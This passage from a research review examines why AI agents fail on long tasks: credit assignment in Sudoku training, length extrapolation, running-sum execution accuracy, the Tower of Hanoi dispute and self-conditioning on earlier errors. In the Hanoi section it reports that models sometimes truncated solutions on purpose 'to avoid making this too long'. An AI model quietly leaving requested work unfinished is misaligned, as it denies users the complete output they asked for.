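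H in this formula is the run length, so wasted turns make the agent's training noisier. On the 15-cell boards, the GRPO agent was reaching its 45-turn cap by the 60th round of training. PPO, which trains a second model to estimate at every turn how well the run is going, ended up solving none of these boards, although the untrained model had solved a tenth of them. With a reward only at the end of each run, the second model never learned to make reliable estimates.

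*Agentic ESOpt* proposes evolution strategies, which avoid the sum over turns. The algorithm randomly changes the model's weights, tests each altered model on whole puzzles, and moves the weights toward the changes that scored well. The method did best at 15 cells but worse than GRPO at 10, as the variance argument would predict. However, its 12.5-point lead at 15 cells is only four puzzles out of 32, and the paper's error margins cover only repeated tests of the same trained agent.

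### Bundled moves and subgoals

Kim and colleagues tried two ways of shortening the task for the agent. One gave it higher-level actions that each contain several moves, and the other broke the overall goal into subgoals. The two methods made training more stable and improved performance on longer tasks.

If an agent fills three cells with each action, a 15-cell board takes five actions, and the sum in the update formula has five terms instead of fifteen. But the agent still has to get fifteen digits right. If each digit has an independent 86% chance of being correct, the agent solves about 10% of the boards whether it enters the digits one at a time or three at a time. Bundling therefore directly eases credit assignment, but it raises the success rate only if the agent chooses better when it considers several cells together, or wastes fewer turns.

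Subgoals can also help with exploration if a program can check them and reward the agent for reaching them. A Sudoku board with 15 empty cells becomes a 10-cell board once five are filled in correctly. The untrained model in *Agentic ESOpt* solved 10.4% of 15-cell boards and 31.3% of 10-cell boards, so it presumably got the first five digits right about a third of the time. Rewarding it at that point would reduce the chance that all eight attempts go unrewarded from 41% to about 4%. A program can easily check a partly filled Sudoku board, but half-finished software may be much harder to score.

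labindex describes a further experiment by Kim and colleagues that artificially lengthened the tasks again during training, after which training eventually collapsed. This would suggest that the number of separate actions does damage of its own, beyond the difficulty of the decisions.

Bundling also makes extrapolation harder to measure. Suppose one agent fills three cells per action and another fills one. If both train on 12-cell boards and are tested on a 24-cell board, the first goes from four actions to eight and the second from 12 to 24. Both have doubled their training length, but the first takes fewer actions in the test than the second took in training. A fair comparison has to give both the number of actions and the number of cells.

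### Success beyond the training length

Kim and colleagues also found that models trained on these shortened tasks did better on longer versions at test time. This may simply be because stable training makes every step more accurate, rather than because shorter training produces skills that generalize better to longer tasks. Suppose one agent gets 97% of steps right and another 99%, on boards of any length. They solve 74% and 90% of 10-cell boards, and 40% and 74% of 30-cell boards. The gap doubles, from about 17 points to 34, even though neither agent's step accuracy changes. Showing better generalization would require comparing each agent's step accuracy within and beyond the training length.

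*h1* reports success rates on tasks slightly longer than those used in training. Its tasks are chains of school arithmetic problems in which each answer supplies a number for the next problem. The model, Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, works through the whole chain in one reply, so it is not an agent in the full sense. It receives a reward only for the final answer. Training began with single problems and lengthened the chains one problem at a time, up to five.

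| Longest chain in training | Chain length tested | Before training | After training | Best result once training included the tested length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 35.1% | 39.4% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 4 | 6.7% | 15.6% | 18.8% |
| 4 | 5 | 3.6% | 9.2% | 9.8% |

Training on single problems produced only about a fifth of the improvement available on chains of two, while training on chains of up to four produced about nine-tenths of the improvement available on chains of five. The model seems to have needed some practice with chains, after which adding one more problem made little difference. The absolute success rates are still low, and the test chains were only one problem longer than the longest in training.

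After training on chains of up to three links, the model solved 37.8% of three-link chains. From that rate, the constant-error baseline predicts 27% on four-link chains, but the model solved 15.6%, or 57% of the prediction. Before any of this training, the model solved 20.1% of three-link chains, which gives a prediction of 11.8% on four-link chains, and it solved 6.7%, again 57% of the prediction. The fourth link was therefore harder than the baseline predicts, but by the same proportion before and after training on chains of up to three. The crafting model of Men and colleagues, by contrast, failed abruptly at the end of its training length, whatever that length was.

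*h1* also argues that accuracy on single problems cannot explain success on chains. Before training, the model solved 82.8% of single problems. Independent errors would give 68.5% on chains of two and 56.8% on chains of three, but the model managed 35.1% and 20.1%. The paper therefore adds a second factor to the baseline:

s_j = p × σ_j × s_(j−1)

Here s_j is the chance that everything is still correct after link j, p is the accuracy on single problems, and σ_j stands for whatever else link j requires, such as keeping track of earlier answers. In support of this, training on single problems raised accuracy on those problems but did little for chains.

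The paper suggests that σ may shrink as chains get longer. Its figures for the untrained model imply σ values of about 0.51, 0.69, 0.40 and 0.64 for the second to fifth links, which are all well below 1 but do not fall steadily. Much of the penalty appears at the second link, so it seems to come more from chaining problems together than from the length of the chain. Part of it may also come from harder arithmetic, because a problem that takes its input from an earlier answer can involve more awkward numbers than the original.

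### Acting toward a waypoint

Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition under which training on nearby goals is enough for distant ones. They study policies that receive a current state and a goal and choose an action. A policy is invariant to planning if it takes the same action toward a distant goal as it would toward a waypoint on the way there. In symbols, for a state s, a goal g and a waypoint w on a shortest path between them,

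π(s, g) = π(s, w)

Suppose the policy acts optimally whenever the goal is less than c steps away, and now faces a goal nearly 2c steps away. Some waypoint on the shortest path lies within c steps of both the start and the goal. The policy takes the same action toward the goal as it would toward that waypoint, and that action is optimal by assumption. So the policy is optimal for goals up to 2c steps away, and repeating the argument extends this to 4c, 8c and so on. Myers and colleagues prove that such policies are possible under certain assumptions, but the proof does not show that ordinary training produces one.

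In Sudoku, the natural waypoint is the same board with a few more correct digits. Filling any empty cell correctly brings the agent closer to both that waypoint and the full solution, so the best move for one is also a best move for the other. An agent could satisfy the condition with a rule such as "find a cell where only one digit is possible and fill it", which does not depend on how many cells remain.

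An agent trained on nearly full boards may learn only to complete rows that have a single gap, rather than the more general rule of filling any cell that has only one possible digit. The narrower rule works well with 5 empty cells and hardly ever with 40, so the agent would look competent throughout its training range but fail on boards with more empty cells, even though the general rule would have solved both. The general rule would also fail on a board where no cell has only one possible digit, but the agent would then need a new technique, which is a separate problem from length.

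The success rates in *Agentic ESOpt* allow a rough estimate of how accuracy per move varies with the number of empty cells. The agent cannot overwrite a cell, so a wrong digit is apparently permanent, and the success rate on a board with n empty cells is the product of the accuracies with n, n − 1 and so on down to 1 cell left. Dividing the success rate at 15 empty cells by the rate at 10 therefore gives the probability of getting the first five moves right on the longer board. For the untrained 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy per move comes out at about 80% with 11 to 15 cells left, 87% with 6 to 10 left and 91% with 1 to 5 left. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the estimates are 89%, 90% and 97%. These figures are imprecise because there are only 32 puzzles at each length, and the boards that an agent reaches by filling the easy cells first may be harder than fresh boards with the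 same number of empty cells.

If this pattern is right, the hard part of a long Sudoku is the beginning. An agent trained on 10-cell boards that faces a 15-cell board must make five correct moves from unfamiliar positions before it reaches positions like those in its training. *Agentic ESOpt* notes that the current board contains all the information a Sudoku agent needs, so the agent doesn't have to read a growing history. In the table-processing workflows of Nie and colleagues, by contrast, the first steps are familiar and the later ones look less and less like anything in training.

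Rush Hour is a stricter test of the condition. A solution may require moving a vehicle away from where it will end up, and a move that seems to clear the way can block it a few moves later. The agent has to choose moves that lead to positions on a short route to the exit, not just any locally valid move. Good extrapolation in Rush Hour would be stronger evidence of invariance to planning than good extrapolation in Sudoku.

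### Why these results look better than the supervised ones

The obvious explanation, feedback on the agent's own runs, may be wrong. When Tong and colleagues gave the same route-finding model both kinds of training on the same problems, reinforcement learning did no better than the other kind on longer paths. Practice at recovering from mistakes would also do little to help in a Sudoku environment like that of *Agentic ESOpt*, because the agent cannot correct a wrong digit.

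The base models also differ. The crafting model started from random weights, while the Sudoku and arithmetic models had already been pretrained on large amounts of text, very likely including worked solutions to similar problems. Even before reinforcement learning, the 4-billion-parameter model could solve some 15-cell boards, so training on short boards may have improved a skill it already had on longer ones. But pretraining alone is not enough. The workflow agent of Nie and colleagues extrapolated poorly even though it started from Qwen3-1.7B, the same model that labindex lists for Kim and colleagues, though the agent had much less relevant skill to build on.

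The model's input at each step may matter more than either. A Sudoku board takes up the same space however many moves the agent has made. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a related experiment without reinforcement learning. The models learned to solve Sudokus in short segments of reasoning, each ending in a summary from which the next segment starts. In one comparison, the test puzzles needed at least 250 times as much reasoning as those in training. The paper attributes the generalization to the segments staying about the same length however long the whole solution is. *Reasoning Cache* combines summaries with reinforcement learning and reports extrapolation to reasoning ten times longer than in training. If summaries work with both kinds of training, a stable input length is a plausible common cause.

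Only Kim and colleagues used bundled actions, which reduce the number of turns in testing as well as in training if the agent keeps using them. *h1* used neither bundled actions nor a fixed-size input, and its evidence of extrapolation is correspondingly modest.

One experiment would separate several of these explanations. Researchers could train two copies of one base model on the same short Sudoku boards, one on correct moves and the other by reinforcement learning, with the same display and one-cell actions for both. If the supervised copy did equally well on longer boards, the feedback could not be the reason for the better results. Repeating the test with the full move history visible, and then with bundled actions, would show how much the display and the one-cell actions each contribute.

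## Accuracy per step when the plan is given

An agent can fail a long task by choosing a wrong step or by carrying out the right step badly. The crafting model of Men and colleagues could fail in either way, because it had to recall recipes, plan a route through them and keep track of its items. Sinha and colleagues removed the choice of steps by giving released models the facts and the plan, then measured how long the models could keep carrying out the plan. As with METR's measurements, the models' training lengths are unknown, so the results do not test length extrapolation.

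### The running-sum task

Sinha and colleagues distinguish planning, deciding what steps to take and in what order, from execution, carrying them out. An agent booking a flight might plan to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, apply any discounts, and then choose by cost and travel time. To execute the plan, it repeatedly retrieves a piece of information and combines it with what it already has. The running-sum task keeps only this pattern.

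The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with an integer from −99 to 99. Each turn lists one or more of these words. The model looks up their values, adds them to a running total that starts at zero, and replies with the new total. The dictionary contains all the knowledge the task needs, and the words listed each turn give the model its plan.

Suppose "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31, "doubt" −64 and "cable" −32. The first turn names "alarm" and "coach", so the correct reply is 88 − 31 = 57. The second names "doubt" and "cable", and the total becomes 57 − 64 − 32 = −39. Two turns of two lookups make a task length of four:

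task length = number of turns × lookups per turn

A 100-step task could therefore be 100 turns with one lookup each or a single turn with 100 lookups. The model writes down its total after every step in the first case, but must complete all the steps before it answers in the second.

### One lookup per turn

The multi-turn test used four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and three Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. Each model worked through 100 sequences, doing one lookup per turn and answering without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns.

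If step accuracy stayed at 99%, task accuracy would still be 86% after 15 turns. The model failed on half the sequences within those 15 turns, which requires an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn, even though it made almost no errors on the first turn. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on, partly because the models' own mistakes stayed in the conversation.

Larger models stayed accurate for more steps in both families, and the benefit of size showed no sign of shrinking. This is surprising, since the task requires no extra knowledge and much smaller models can already do the first step. Repeated sampling did not reproduce the benefit of size. When Sinha and colleagues took a majority vote over several answers from the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model at each turn, the model improved only slightly.

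Some errors were failures to follow the answer format. These were fairly rare for most models (a fraction of around 0.1) but more common for Qwen3-8B, which tended to write out the whole addition instead of just the total. This counted as a mistake because it amounts to written reasoning, which the rules forbade.

Models stayed near perfect over many turns when tested only on looking up words or only on adding two numbers. When they received the numbers directly and only had to keep a running total, their accuracy fell slowly, and by much less than in the full task. The difficulty seems to come from having to look up a value and update a remembered total together.

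*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored the parts of a 400-step task separately and found a result consistent with this. Qwen3-8B, again without written reasoning, read one record per turn. It had to number the record, copy its code in capitals, add two integers from it, and flag any code that had appeared before. Over 20 sequences, it made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Errors in copying and adding stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step. Errors in flagging repeats rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, but the later repeats also included codes that had last appeared much further back.

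The model must carry both the record number and the running total from turn to turn. Serval points out that the record number always goes up by one, so the model can get it right by continuing an obvious pattern, whereas the running total needs a lookup and a two-digit addition every time. A model can evidently carry a value for hundreds of steps when the update is easy enough.

Accuracy also depends on how difficult the lookup is at each step. In *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning*, Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave models a list of rules for moving between named states. For example, the action "red" might lead from "cat" to "desk". They compared two sets of 80 rules, one with 2 states and 40 actions, the other with 40 states and 2 actions. After 50 steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash had about 50% task accuracy on the first set and 100% on the second. Samiei and colleagues suggest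 that the model had trouble picking one rule out of 40 similar ones for the same state. An error rate of 1.4% per step is enough to produce the 50% figure.

### Many lookups in one turn

Sinha and colleagues measured how many lookups a model could sum in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, no model managed more than six, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of V3, managed more than 100. Written reasoning lets a model record the intermediate totals it would otherwise have to compute internally. Samiei and colleagues saw the same contrast on a smaller scale. When they asked for two actions per turn instead of one, performance collapsed, and written reasoning recovered much of the loss.

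The figures for the leading reasoning models date from 2025. The last column gives the constant error rate per step that would produce 80% success at that length.

| Model | Longest sum at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Each of these models attempted only 20 to 50 sequences at a given length. With 20 sequences, an observed rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 58% to 92%, so the gap between Claude and Grok could easily be chance. GPT-5's lead is probably too large to be chance. Brief reasoning may have helped, since reasoning models could write at most 32,000 tokens, which is fewer than 15 per lookup at the length GPT-5 reached. Sinha and colleagues checked, though, that their limits left enough room for the computation.

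These lengths are not comparable with the 15 turns of the earlier test, which measured task accuracy and so counted mistakes even if the model later corrected them. Here only the final total is scored, so a model can correct a mistake in its reasoning without lowering its score. The implied error rates therefore cover only mistakes that still affected the final answer.

A sum can also be computed out of order, by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding those results in pairs, and so on, with much of the work done at the same time. In theory, a transformer, the type of network behind these models, could learn to add a whole list in a fixed number of layers. A future model might then score well without executing a long sequence of steps. The multi-turn version avoids this problem because the words arrive one turn at a time.

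To guard against the shortcut, Sinha and colleagues also had the models multiply 2×2 matrices instead of working with integers, a task generally believed to be one that can't be done with this kind of parallel computation. Without written reasoning, no model could multiply even two matrices, and with it they could multiply substantially more. However, the numbers in a matrix product grow as the chain gets longer, so the later steps involve harder arithmetic than the earlier ones.

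### Later measurements

The personal blog post *AI Hedonic Treadmill* describes an informal repeat of the running-sum task over 500 steps with written reasoning. GLM-4 32B got 93% fully correct, Grok-4-fast 75% and gpt-oss-120b 49%. The blogger suspected a problem with the service that ran the models, so these figures are only a rough indication.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) describes a more demanding test, in which gpt-oss-120b had to compute MD5, a standard algorithm that turns a message into a 32-character code. The prompt explains the procedure, and ordinary software does the arithmetic. The model has to make 196 tool calls in the right order, passing four large numbers from one call to the next. Any mistake in these numbers makes the final code wrong.

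On the main service the researchers used, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a code got it right. That is 62%, compared with the 14% that a 1% error rate per call would give. Another 71 runs never produced a code. Some were development runs that the researchers aborted, and others looped or stopped early. Counting all 71 as failures would lower the success rate to 20%.

Seven of the longer runs jumped from round 39 of the algorithm to round 48, and all seven failed. This kind of error cannot occur in the running sum, because each turn specifies the next word. A model given a whole procedure at the start has to keep track of its place as well as carry out each step.

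### The dispute over long puzzles

The distinction between planning and execution became contentious in June 2025, when *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks (31 moves), but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight (127 or 255 moves). Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of their token budget left. The paper concluded that such models fail to develop generalizable problem-solving abilities.

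Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the test design. Some of the River Crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people cross in a small boat under certain restrictions, had no solution. In the Tower of Hanoi, models sometimes cut their answers short on purpose, and one wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the 15-disk solution, several models wrote a correct one, though there were few trials. This is good evidence that the models have learned the algorithm, but it doesn't test whether they can carry it out.

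The output limit explains less than Lawsen first thought. The comment's corrected estimate is that a full solution for 12 or 13 disks fits within 64,000 tokens, but most models failed on much smaller towers. In a revision of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable puzzles and the largest towers. They also reported that on the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came around move 40, long before the answer could reach the output limit.

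Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) found some support for both sides in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that output length would not limit it, and it still began to fail at around eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the number of moves was a poor guide to difficulty. The model reliably moved 100 pairs with a four-person boat, which can take 200 moves, but struggled with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where far fewer sequences of moves are legal.

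In the experiment most relevant to the dispute, Shojaee and colleagues put the solution algorithm in the prompt. Performance did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The same happened in Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, so prior memorisation of the Hanoi algorithm is a less likely explanation. Shojaee and colleagues interpret the result as a limit on models' ability to follow logical steps. Sinha and colleagues reply that the models knew the plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves, and then failed to execute it.

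Both groups think that a model can fail to carry out a correct plan it has been given. They disagree about whether to call this a failure of reasoning, which is partly a matter of terminology, and about how lasting the problem is. The running-sum results favour Sinha and colleagues on how lasting it is, because larger models and written reasoning both increased the length of task that models could manage.

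Their argument from the early moves is weaker. The puzzle checker tested whether each move was legal, and a model can make many legal moves without following the plan. A small, steady error rate also doesn't easily explain when the first errors occurred. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 moves before failing with 10 disks, but failed before move 50 with 12. The shortest 12-disk solution begins with the same 1,023 moves that solve the 10-disk puzzle, so a model following that plan with a fixed error rate should get about equally far in both. Unless the difference is noise, puzzle size changed how the model handled even the opening moves.

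Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue for a more fundamental limit. They propose that the error rate rises with each step d:

ε(d) = ε₀ + γ × d / L

Here ε₀ is the initial error rate, γ sets how fast errors grow, and L is the number of steps over which the model can still use its earlier work reliably. Guo and colleagues attribute the growth to attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to draw on earlier text, becoming more diffuse as the reasoning gets longer. On puzzles about rearranging items, GPT-4o's accuracy was 78% at a task length of 10 and 34% at 30. A constant error rate would give 47% at 30, so the extra decline is moderate. Fine-tuning on solutions of the ideal length added only 0.9 percentage points, which they take as evidence that the architecture limits performance.

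However, the models in that study had to find the solutions themselves, and longer puzzles may be harder to plan. Guo and colleagues also estimated the error rates from overall accuracy at each length instead of scoring the steps. The results therefore can't show how much of the error came from worse execution and how much from harder planning.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed that the individual Hanoi moves are well within reach. Their system solved a puzzle of more than a million moves without a mistake. It made a fresh model call for every move, containing only the information needed for that move, and sampled answers until one led all others by k votes. If each vote is independently correct with probability p and there is one competing wrong answer, the chance of choosing correctly is

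P(correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99, a lead of three votes would give about a 34% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves of a 20-disk puzzle, and a lead of four votes about 99%. The system also discarded badly formatted answers, which tend to signal other mistakes. Relatively small models without extended reasoning were enough. But software divided the task into steps and passed the state from one step to the next, so the result doesn't show that a model could do the same in one long answer. *LEAD* (2026) likewise attributes failures on long puzzles mainly to execution errors and considers dividing the task this way necessary for stable performance.

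Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) also report collapse in newer models. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, they tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine kinds of puzzle. They argue that genuine reasoning should decline gradually as puzzles get harder, and that an abrupt drop points to brittle shortcuts. But in the Tower of Hanoi, a constant error rate per move can also produce an abrupt drop, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right, however many disks there are, would solve 77% of eight-disk puzzles, 36% of ten-disk puzzles and 2% of twelve-disk puzzles.

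When models must make their own plans, execution is only part of the problem. When *LongCoT* was released, GPT 5.2 scored 9.8% on its 2,500 problems, which are made of individually manageable steps. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models got worse at a simplified box-pushing puzzle once solutions exceeded 25 moves. Giving them planning software helped only modestly, which suggests that they also had trouble counting and keeping track of positions.

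*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* examined more than 3,100 agent runs in four domains and used a language model to classify the causes of failure. Planning and memory failures became dominant as tasks grew longer. Agents in these domains must choose among many possible actions, which the running sum never requires. Sinha and colleagues therefore describe progress on their running-sum task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

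## How a model's earlier errors affect its later steps

In the running-sum task, where a model adds a looked-up number to a total at every turn, step accuracy fell as the run went on. By turn 100, the conversation is longer and contains many of the model's own replies, some of them wrong. Either change could explain the fall.

A model makes more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. An agent that handles long inputs well might therefore still lose accuracy on long tasks, because more mistakes accumulate in its context over a long run.

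### Rewriting the chat history

When a model runs on its own, its mistakes accumulate as the run gets longer, so observing more runs cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues therefore wrote the model's earlier replies themselves, in its usual format, and made a chosen share of them wrong. They then asked the model for the next total and scored that reply.

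At turn 100, the conversation is about equally long whether none or all of the earlier replies are wrong, so the effect of errors can be separated from the effect of length. If accuracy is lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when every earlier reply is correct, the drop is due to length. Any further drop as the share of wrong replies rises is due to the errors.

Smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when their history was fully correct, and their accuracy dropped further with each increase in planted errors. Larger models coped better with length, and the three largest (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But their accuracy also fell steadily as the planted errors increased. Sinha and colleagues describe self-conditioning, the tendency of earlier errors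 to lead to later ones, as increasing with model size, though a model that starts out nearly perfect also has more accuracy to lose.

Adding 12 to a wrong total of 53 is as easy as adding 12 to the correct total of 52, so harder arithmetic does not explain why earlier errors lead to more errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the model continues the pattern of errors. Much of its training consists of predicting the most likely next piece of text, and a conversation full of wrong answers probably continues with another one. The ability to continue patterns also lets models learn a task from examples in the prompt. Larger models are better at learning this way, which would explain why increasing a model's size does not prevent the effect.

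How much damage this does in a free run depends on how strongly accuracy responds to the errors. Suppose the error rate at each step is

e = e₀ + k × f

where e₀ is the rate with a clean history, f is the share of earlier replies that were wrong, and k is the strength of self-conditioning. In a free run, the model's errors become part of f, and if k is below 1 the error rate eventually settles at e₀ / (1 − k). With e₀ at 4%, a k of 0.5 doubles the error rate to 8%, while a k of 0.9 raises it to 40%. When k is close to 1, the rate also takes a long time to settle, so accuracy would keep falling over hundreds of turns. The straight-line relationship is only an assumption, but it shows why the slope of the decline matters as much as its existence.

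A mistake can also persist without causing new ones. In the 400-step record-keeping task described earlier, Serval altered one of Qwen3-8B's replies at about step 100 so that its record number was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the number was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. Every later answer was wrong, but the model still added one correctly each time, so its step accuracy did not fall, whereas self-conditioning lowers step accuracy.

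Serval also found a decline that self-conditioning cannot explain. Errors at spotting repeated codes still rose late in runs when Serval counted only the steps before a run's first mistake of any kind. This is weak evidence about the effect of length, because there were only five late errors on each of two machines and some later repeats were harder to spot.

Nie and colleagues found that accuracy falls beyond the training length even when the preceding steps are correct. This is a clearer case because the agent's own mistakes cannot have caused the fall.

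### Why reasoning models held steady

Qwen3 models with thinking enabled did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level regardless of the share of planted errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong. These models write out their reasoning before each reply, and the harness deleted that reasoning before the next turn.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the task right, so it may weaken the model's tendency to continue whatever is in the context. Alternatively, deleting the earlier reasoning may make the model work out each turn independently. They inspected the reasoning and found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

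If so, the models may have been avoiding their earlier errors rather than resisting their influence. The conversation contains every word the user has listed, so a model that can add a long list could recompute the total from the beginning without using its previous replies. Models without written reasoning could not do this, since none of those tested could add more than six numbers in a single turn. An agent whose next step depends on the results of its earlier work could not do this either.

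Prompting Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not stop them from getting worse as planted errors increased, even when a program had written matching reasoning for the earlier turns. This does not show which of the two explanations is right, because the Gemma histories, unlike the Qwen3 ones, kept the earlier reasoning. Sinha and colleagues tried removing that reasoning for models prompted in this way, but the models then stopped reasoning altogether.

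Two experiments could separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of deleting earlier reasoning. Researchers could leave Qwen3's earlier reasoning in the context, rewritten to lead to the planted answers. If accuracy still held steady, deletion would not be the reason. They could also train a copy of the same base model to reason using only examples, without reinforcement learning, and delete its reasoning after each turn. If that copy's accuracy also held steady, reinforcement learning would not be necessary.

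Two studies have varied one of these factors, whether earlier reasoning stays in the context, but neither planted errors. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that keeping earlier reasoning improved Qwen3 models' scores by roughly 2–5% on a multi-turn tool-calling benchmark. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) counted rule violations by Qwen3 agents. Reasoning at the current turn kept violations rare whether or not the earlier reasoning was kept. When a Qwen3-8B agent did not reason at the current turn, keeping all its earlier reasoning prevented about 3.5 violations per 100 decisions.

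Deleting earlier reasoning therefore did not help in either study, which counts somewhat against the second explanation. But most of the retained reasoning was presumably sound, and flawed reasoning could still spread from turn to turn.

### Self-checking prompts and shorter histories

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models do better when asked to check their work. They told models to verify their last total at every turn and, if necessary, recalculate the whole sum before continuing. Gemma 3 models with step-by-step reasoning improved in the early turns, but the checking used so much text that they ran out of context window sooner, and their performance then collapsed more sharply. Qwen3 models with thinking enabled barely improved. They sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking, which is unsurprising because recalculating the whole sum is itself a long task.

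When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in the context of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, accuracy held up for longer, and shorter windows helped more. A shorter window both removes old mistakes and reduces the amount of text, so this result does not show which change helped. The approach also relies on a special feature of the task, which is that the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns.

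*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) compared ways of shortening real multi-turn conversations. Replacing the model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries, or keeping only the latest exchange, often gave responses as good as those with the full history, using about an eighth of the context. One reason is that 36.4% of the users' messages made sense on their own. But when a message refers to an earlier reply, deleting that reply removes content the model needs, as *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) points out.

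Another option is to remind the model of the correct state. In Serval's test, giving the true record number before every message corrected the planted error within two steps in all 20 runs. In a harder version, with irrelevant text before each message, Serval gave a single reminder after the first counting error, and the correction lasted to the end in only 4 of 15 runs. In both tests the evaluator supplied the true number, which a real harness may not know.

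Keeping a failed tool call in the context can make an agent more likely to repeat it. After a call fails, the usual harness adds the call and its error message to the context. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) measured how this addition changed the probability of the same call in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Among four candidate calls, the failed one's probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

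To find the cause, Gumaan also tried a neutral reply that acknowledged the call without saying whether it had worked. This splits the change in log-probability into two parts:

total change = (call with neutral reply − no call) + (call with error message − call with neutral reply)

The increase has two parts, the effect of having the failed call's text in the context and the effect of the information that the call failed. The text accounted for 83% of the increase. Deleting the failed call and starting again produced the most verbatim repeats of any method tested, because a model that always picks its most probable output produces the same output from the same context. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the increase.

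The effect was weaker in each family's larger models, so it may be small in the models behind most current agents. It also involves repeating one wrong action, whereas the running-sum experiment measured new errors.

Restoring an agent to an earlier point has a similar limitation. Wang and colleagues estimate that going back to just before the first fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs mentioned earlier. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again.

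### Mistakes in the record and mistakes in the task

Nie and colleagues introduced a different kind of error, an invalid call that the tools rejected. They tested two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, both trained on sixteen-operation workflows. One was trained with the full view, which displays the contents of every table, and the other with a compact view, which displays only the tables needed for the next operation. Each test began after four correct operations. The evaluator then made the same invalid call in every run and handed control to the model, with 27 calls left for the remaining twelve operations.

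| View in training | View in testing | Completed, no planted error | Completed after planted error | Average calls after the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 50/50 | 50/50 | 12.0 |
| Full | Compact | 50/50 | 50/50 | 12.0 |
| Compact | Full | 0/50 | 0/50 | 27.0 |
| Compact | Compact | 49/50 | 49/50 | 12.3 |

The planted error probably made little difference to either version, since each did exactly as well in separate runs without it. So the large gap between their results probably doesn't reflect different abilities to recover. The compact-trained version failed in the full view because it could not reliably choose the right operations there. Even with a correct history restored before each step, it chose correctly only 42% of the time.

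The design also made self-conditioning unlikely to appear. The harness rebuilds the prompt at every step from the current tables and the latest error message, if there is one. Once the model makes a valid call, the only trace of the earlier mistake is a slightly lower count of remaining calls. The rejected call also changed none of the tables, so the model had nothing to repair.

A wrong running total is harder to recover from because the conversation is the only place where the total is stored. A wrong reply is therefore both a bad example and a wrong starting point for the next sum. When Sinha and colleagues corrected the history, they also corrected the total. In an agent's environment, however, a harness can clean up the record of a mistake without fixing the wrong file or database entry.

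Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested that situation in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. In their main benchmark, an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up values with tools. They paused 319 runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value, edited the history, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. They then measured what share of the next two or three unfinished entries ended up correct. These entries usually included the wrong one.

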